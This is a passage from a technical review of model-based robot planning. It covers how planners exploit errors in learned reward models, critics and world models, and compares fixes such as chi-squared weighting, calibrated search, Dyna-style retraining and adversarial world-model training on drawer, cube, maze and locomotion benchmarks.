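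More labels helped in one task. With 2,000 labels, hard search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948 but lowered it on the plate-sliding task from 977 to 319. The problem also persisted with learned dynamics and with a reward model that used camera images. The image model ranked held-out pairs about as well as the original, but hard search with it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

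### Error spread times distance moved

Bakshi and Bose derive a limit on how misleading a search can be. Let eᵢ be the error in plan i's score and wᵢ its weight, scaled so that the average weight is 1. With no search, every weight is 1. The distance moved is

s = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²),

and σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors over the proposals. The predicted gain from search is the weighted average score minus the plain average, and the true gain is the same difference for true returns. Then

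|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σₑ × s.

The proof starts from the difference between the two gains, which is the average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē), where ē is the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the product of the spread of the weights and the spread of the errors. An error shared by all the plans cancels out, as in the earlier examples. The worst case occurs when the plans with the largest errors get the most weight.

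The guaranteed gain is therefore the predicted gain minus σₑ × s. Suppose the scores of 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σₑ is 0.5. If the planner spreads its weight equally over the best k plans, s is √(256/k − 1):

| Plans with equal weight | Predicted gain | Distance moved | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 2.8 | 16.0 | −5.2 |
| Best 32 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
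| Best 64 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Best 128 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Picking at random from the best 64 plans is equivalent to a quantilizer with q = 0.25. The guarantee is weakest when the planner always picks the single best plan. It weakens further as the number of candidates grows, because s grows roughly with the square root of that number, while the highest score, if scores are normally distributed, rises much more slowly.

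The predicted gain cannot exceed s times the standard deviation of the scores. If σₑ is at least as large as that standard deviation, no weights can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to search. In the scorer's own units, this threshold means that search can guarantee a gain only if scores and true returns are positively correlated over the planner's proposals.

Below the threshold, the best guarantee comes from the chi-squared rule,

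wᵢ = max(0, (scoreᵢ − c)/λ).

The cut-off c keeps the average weight at 1, and the planner adjusts λ until λ × s equals σₑ. A plan that scores 4 points above the cut-off gets twice the weight of one that scores 2 points above it. With MPPI's exponential weights at λ = 1, the first plan would get 7.4 times the weight of the second. The name comes from the chi-squared divergence, which is s².

When given the true error spread, this rule lost nothing at any of the 2,042 states tested and gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average. Hard MPPI gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state in each setting it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that plans hundreds of times per episode has many chances to reach such a state.

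### Which fixes worked

A real robot doesn't know σₑ. Disagreement among five reward models underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because the models share many of their mistakes. Bakshi and Bose estimate it from the planner's own proposals instead. Someone ranks 100 pairs of them, and c is now the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the same order. If scores and returns are normally distributed, the correlation is

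ρ = sin(π(c − ½)),

and the rule sets σₑ to √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. If the model orders 75% of the pairs correctly, ρ is 0.71 and so is this factor. At 50% or less, the planner doesn't search.

The table below compares fixes under hard search, except in the last two rows, where the fixes set their own temperature. The cautious ensemble scores each plan by the mean of five models' estimates minus their standard deviation.

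| Fix | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Chi-squared, mean of five models | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Chi-squared, automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

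The cautious ensemble worked on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the planner reached overrated states on which the models disagreed. It failed with human labels and on the plate task. Chi-squared weights at a fixed temperature helped mainly by making the planner search less. Within each task, the true return depended mostly on how unequal the weights were, regardless of which formula produced them.

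The calibrated rule was the safest on the arm and succeeded in every run. It kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. But not searching did as well or better there, with returns of 852, 852 and 1,051, so the rule was safe mostly because it hardly searched. With human labels, calibration switched the search off every time. The rule beat the cloned policy only on Hopper.

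These calibrations ranked the pairs by their true returns, which aren't available on a real robot. When one author ranked the pairs instead, the rule relied too heavily on a model trained on that author's labels, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. The first set of rankings also worked once the calculation accounted for ties, which made up roughly 70% of the pairs. This method can't detect a mistake shared by the person who labels the training data and the person who checks the model.

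Search helped in the window-opening task, where hard search raised the return from 295, the return without search, to between 375 and 392 at every number of labels tested. Adding noise to the cloned policy's plan lowered the return by only 0.33 standard deviations there, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 in the other tasks, and choosing among the noisy plans more than made up for this loss. The calibrated rule achieved only part of this gain because it was too conservative.

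The largest improvement on the drawer came from better labels. Bakshi and Bose trained a reward model on 250 pairs of clips, planned with it, and used the resulting episodes for another 250 pairs. With the same total of 500 labels, hard search returned 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the return to 975, and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. This was better than the cloned policy's 898 and about as good as using 2,000 labels on the original data.

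## Training on the states that planning reaches

On the drawer task, new labels on the planner's own episodes helped more than any limit on search. The world model can also train on what happens when the robot executes its plans, or, without new trials, on slightly altered copies of recorded steps. The critic can train on predicted latent states as well as encoded images, since it has to rate predicted states during planning.

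### A planner that exploited imagined grasps

RP1, the planner by Sommer and Schilling, starts from a plan in which every command is zero. A network then revises the plan eight times. Each time, it receives the current plan, the critic's value for the predicted end state and the gradient of that value, and it outputs a change to the plan. Training rewards the network for final plans that the critic rates well, while the world model stays frozen and the robot executes nothing. This also reinforces changes that raise the value only because the model is wrong.

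That happened on the cube task described earlier, where LeWorldModel predicted a held cube after missed grasps. RP1 limits every command to within 2.5 standard deviations of the recorded commands, but less extreme commands can still cause a near miss.

Sommer and Schilling corrected the world model with a loop based on Dyna. They ran the trained planners for 1,800 episodes with goals 25 steps away and 1,800 with goals 100 steps away. They then trained the world model for one epoch on an equal mixture of these episodes and the original expert recordings, with a penalty for changing its image encodings too much. Finally, they retrained the planner in the corrected model.

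They did this for LeWorldModel and for PLDM, a similar world model from 2025. They also report a normalised score, on which the 56% achieved by an idle arm counts as zero,

100 × (success − 56) / (100 − 56).

| World model | Success before | Success after | Normalised before | Normalised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

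Failures fell by about a third with LeWorldModel and by more than half with PLDM. Sommer and Schilling also saw far fewer imagined grasps with LeWorldModel, though they give no count. They didn't compare this with equally long training on the expert recordings alone, so some of the gain could come from training longer.

They ran two rounds for each model and kept the one that did better on separate validation problems. With PLDM, validation success was 83.25% after one round and 90.33% after two. With LeWorldModel, it was 93.00% after one round and 92.75% after two, so the second round did not improve it. The loop reduced the exploitation but did not end it, and they did not establish when it returns.

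### Online world modelling

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra, Agrawal and colleagues apply the same idea to gradient-based planners. Their method, online world modelling, takes the first and last state of a recorded sequence and uses the planner to search for actions that connect them. A simulator executes these actions, the encoder turns the resulting images into latent states, and the world model trains on these real outcomes. The procedure then repeats with the updated model. They used 6,000 such plans for PushT, 1,920 for Wall and 500 for PointMaze, where a ball must roll through a maze.

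The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 problems, with replanning after every planned action. All the models are versions of DINO-WM. The adversarial method is described next.

| Task | Original, gradient | Online, gradient | Adversarial, gradient | Original, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

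Online modelling helped only on PointMaze. Even there, it lowered success when the planner could search only once, from 24% to 14% for the gradient planner and from 90% to 62% for CEM.

Surprisingly, success on PushT stayed at 76% after online training, even though the training corrected the errors it was meant to correct. The original model predicted the planner's sequences less accurately than the expert's, and after online training it no longer did. The gradient planner may have been getting stuck before it reached a good plan, which more accurate predictions would not necessarily prevent.

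### Training on perturbed latent states

Adversarial world modelling needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it looks for small changes to the latent state and the action that make the model's prediction worse, and then trains the model on the changed inputs. Each number in the inputs gets its own change δ, which starts at a random value between −ε and ε. The method computes the gradient g of the squared prediction error with respect to δ and takes one step:

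δ ← clip(δ + 1.25ε × sign(g), −ε, ε).

The clip keeps δ within the allowed range, and ε is a chosen fraction of the data's typical spread. Suppose a recorded command is 0.40, ε is 0.05 and δ starts at −0.01. If a larger command would increase the error, the step raises δ to 0.0525, the clip reduces it to 0.05, and the model trains on a command of 0.45.

The training target is still the state that followed the original command of 0.40, so the model learns to react less sharply to small changes, not where a command of 0.45 would really lead. This gives the gradient planner a smoother cost function to descend. Large changes are risky because the target stays the same. Changing the visual latent state by half a standard deviation or more could lower success considerably, probably because the changed state encoded a different scene.

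As the table shows, the gradient planner with an adversarially trained model matched or beat CEM with the original model on all four tasks, in about a tenth of the planning time. Adversarial training raised the gradient planner's score from 74 to 79 on a task with loose grains and from 18 to 39 on one with a rope. Both tasks are scored from 0 to 100 by how well the final shape matches the goal. LeWorldModel's results also improved with adversarial training, from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall.

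Training takes about twice as many gradient computations as usual. On PointMaze, searching for the worst change with three steps instead of one lengthened an epoch from 120 to 201 minutes and left success at 94% in that test.

The perturbations' share of the gain is less certain. Parthasarathy and colleagues varied the perturbation size on Wall, including zero, and saw no consistent effect on success as long as the changes to the visual latent state stayed moderate. Extra training without perturbations may therefore explain part of the improvement on that task. Wall is also the task whose recordings contain wrong position labels, which adversarial training doesn't correct.

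Adversarial training can also help planners that don't use gradients, such as CEM. With a single search on PushT, it raised CEM's success rate from 78% to 94%. Tian and colleagues list this work among those that describe CEM as comparatively robust to model errors, but in their own tests CEM often ended in adversarial plans.

A simpler way to change the model's inputs is to train it on its own predictions. *CARE-WM* (2026) describes a mismatch in LeWorldModel, which learns to predict the next latent state from encoded observations but has to predict from its own earlier predictions during planning. *Back on Track* (2026) presents a planner whose world model predicts physical states instead of latent ones. Training gradually lengthens the model's rollouts from 1 to 16 steps and compares every predicted state with the recorded one. This prepares the model for its own accumulated errors, but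 only along recorded actions. The planner therefore also draws its candidates from a proposal based on the collected actions, which reduces exploitation of the model but doesn't eliminate it.

### Which latent states the critic trains on

Even with an improved world model, a critic can meet unfamiliar inputs if it has trained only on encoded images. The systems covered so far, together with the VPFlow system described below, handle this differently:

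| System | Latent states in the critic's training | Source of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| RP1 | Encoded images | Recorded steps and the critic's own estimates |
| TD-MPC2 | Predictions for recorded actions | Recorded rewards and the critic's own estimates |
| VPFlow | Predictions for recorded actions | Recorded number of steps to the goal |
| Dreamer | Predictions for the policy's own actions | Predicted rewards and the critic's own estimates |

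Dreamer's critic is trained on the widest range of imagined states, including those that follow actions absent from the recorded data. But its training targets also come from the world model. If the model predicts a held cube after a missed grasp, the rest of the imagined trajectory carries that cube to the goal, and the critic learns to assign a high value to the state before the miss. More training on imagined trajectories doesn't correct this error, because it only fits the critic more closely to the model's predictions.

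RP1's critic estimates how many steps remain until the goal. It trains on encoded recordings, but the planner applies it only to predicted end states. The table extends the earlier comparison of this critic with the latent distance to more settings. Success rates are in per cent and the Reacher tolerances in radians:

| Task | World model | CEM, distance | CEM, critic | RP1, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
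| TwoRoom, 25 steps | LeWorldModel | 84.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | PLDM | 93.3 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | LeWorldModel | 13.3 | 73.0 | 99.3 |
| TwoRoom, 100 steps | PLDM | 52.0 | 49.3 | 94.0 |
| Reacher, 0.1 | LeWorldModel | 98.7 | 88.0 | 100.0 |
| Reacher, 0.1 | PLDM | 96.7 | 75.3 | 99.3 |
| Reacher, 0.05 | LeWorldModel | 80.3 | 63.3 | 95.3 |
| Reacher, 0.05 | PLDM | 80.0 | 56.3 | 87.3 |

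In TwoRoom, the critic helped CEM in three of four cases, but on Reacher, CEM did 11 to 24 points worse with it. RP1 used the critic on Reacher and beat CEM regardless of which scorer CEM used, so the critic must contain enough information to solve the task. This makes it more likely that CEM was finding end states that the critic overrates.

The comparison isn't quite fair to CEM, though. Sommer and Schilling saved six versions of the critic and six of the planner, tested all 36 pairs in the simulator, and kept the pair that succeeded most often. This selection can discard planners that exploit the critic, and it favours critics that happen to work well with RP1. In six of the ten settings, the chosen planner was the one with the least training, 2,000 steps. This may be because longer training led to more exploitation, but ties were also broken in favour of shorter training.

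### Predicted states that only need the right value

A critic can also learn the real value of a wrongly predicted state. Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, train the world model and the critic together for this purpose and never ask the model to predict the next latent state correctly. They pick a later state from the same recording as the goal, so the number of steps d to the goal is known. With a reward of −1 for every step before the goal, the return is

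R(d) = −(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, this is −4.1 for 5 steps and −8.8 for 20. The model then predicts up to 16 steps ahead from a recorded state, using the recorded actions, and training minimises the average of

[V(ẑₜ₊ₕ, g) − R(dₜ₊ₕ)]²,

where ẑₜ₊ₕ is the latent state predicted h steps ahead, g is the encoded goal and dₜ₊ₕ is the number of steps that really remained.

Suppose a recorded grasp misses, and the arm needs 20 more steps to try again and reach the goal. The critic's target for the predicted state after the miss is −8.8, regardless of what the model predicted. After a successful grasp with 5 steps left, the target is −4.1. If the model predicted the same held cube in both cases, the critic couldn't fit both targets, so training pushes the two predictions apart. As in Talvitie's bound, a plan's score can be right even if the predicted states are wrong.

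The targets contain no value estimates, so bootstrapping can't spread errors. But they reflect how quickly the recorded behaviour reached each goal, which may be much slower than necessary. Hu and Xu acknowledge that the resulting movements aren't always smooth or efficient.

On 17 OGBench datasets with physical states, VPFlow succeeded in 63.2% of episodes on average, compared with 32.9% for the best method without a world model. On 13 datasets with images, the figures were 37.6% and 27.5%. LeWorldModel, PLDM and TD-MPC2 scored zero on 12 of the 13. Hu and Xu tuned VPFlow's planner separately for each dataset by its success rate, while these three used shared planning settings, so VPFlow's lead over them probably overstates the advantage of its training method.

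In an ablation, Hu and Xu trained a second version whose critic learned only from encoded states and whose world model learned to match the next encoded state. On four datasets, this made the world model's predictions between ten and a hundred million times more accurate, but the success rate didn't improve on any of them. It fell from 78.4% to 28.0% on a task with several household objects and from 79.2% to 0% on an image task with one cube.

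In the image task, the encoder had learned nearly identical latent states for all images. Adding LeWorldModel's safeguard against this narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The household task used physical states without a learned encoder, so this explanation can't apply there. The more likely cause is that the critic had never trained on predicted states. But the ablation changed both the critic's inputs and the model's objective. Training a critic on an accurate model's predictions would separate their effects, but Hu and Xu don't report this test.

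Training on predicted states also doesn't make the critic safe to search against. VPFlow's planner doesn't vary the actions directly. It has a policy network that turns random noise into 16 actions resembling the recorded ones, and it searches for noise that leads to a high score. Hu and Xu compared this with other searches, all using the same trained networks. These are average success rates in per cent:

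| Search | Locomotion | Manipulation | All 30 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 8.3 | 28.0 |
| CEM over actions | 22.6 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| CEM over noise | 53.2 | 31.5 | 40.2 |
| VPFlow's search over noise | 72.2 | 38.7 | 52.1 |

CEM over actions started from the policy's plan and made it much worse on average. The critic had trained on predicted states, but only those that follow recorded actions, and an unrestricted search soon reaches others. Both versions of CEM reused settings tuned for VPFlow's search, which may explain some of the difference. Even with the search over noise, success on some datasets peaked and then declined with more iterations while the predicted score kept rising. Hu and Xu suggest adding an uncertainty estimate or a pessimistic penalty.

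### The cost of real outcomes

All of RP1's trials took place in simulation. One round of corrections on the cube task took up to 450,000 time steps. At ten commands per second, that would be 12.5 hours on a real arm, not counting the time to put the cube back. Choosing among the 36 pairs of critic and planner took another 43,200 episodes for each combination of task and world model. For goals 25 steps away, those episodes would take up to 60 hours at the same rate.

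Running plans to correct a model can also be dangerous, since the most useful plans for this are those the model wrongly predicts will succeed. A robot that misses a cube does no harm, but a car following a plan that exploits a model error may hit something. In strictly offline settings, the agent can't run such trials. It can still train on perturbed or predicted states, but the recorded data doesn't include the outcomes of the new plans.

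When plans can be tried in the real environment, each correction covers only the plans that the current planner proposes. The retrained planner searches a changed model and may find an error that no earlier plan revealed. Correcting the world model also does not fix the critic's errors, so the critic has to train on the real outcomes too. Even then, as TD-MPC2 showed, the planner's data may leave out the actions that the critic overrates.
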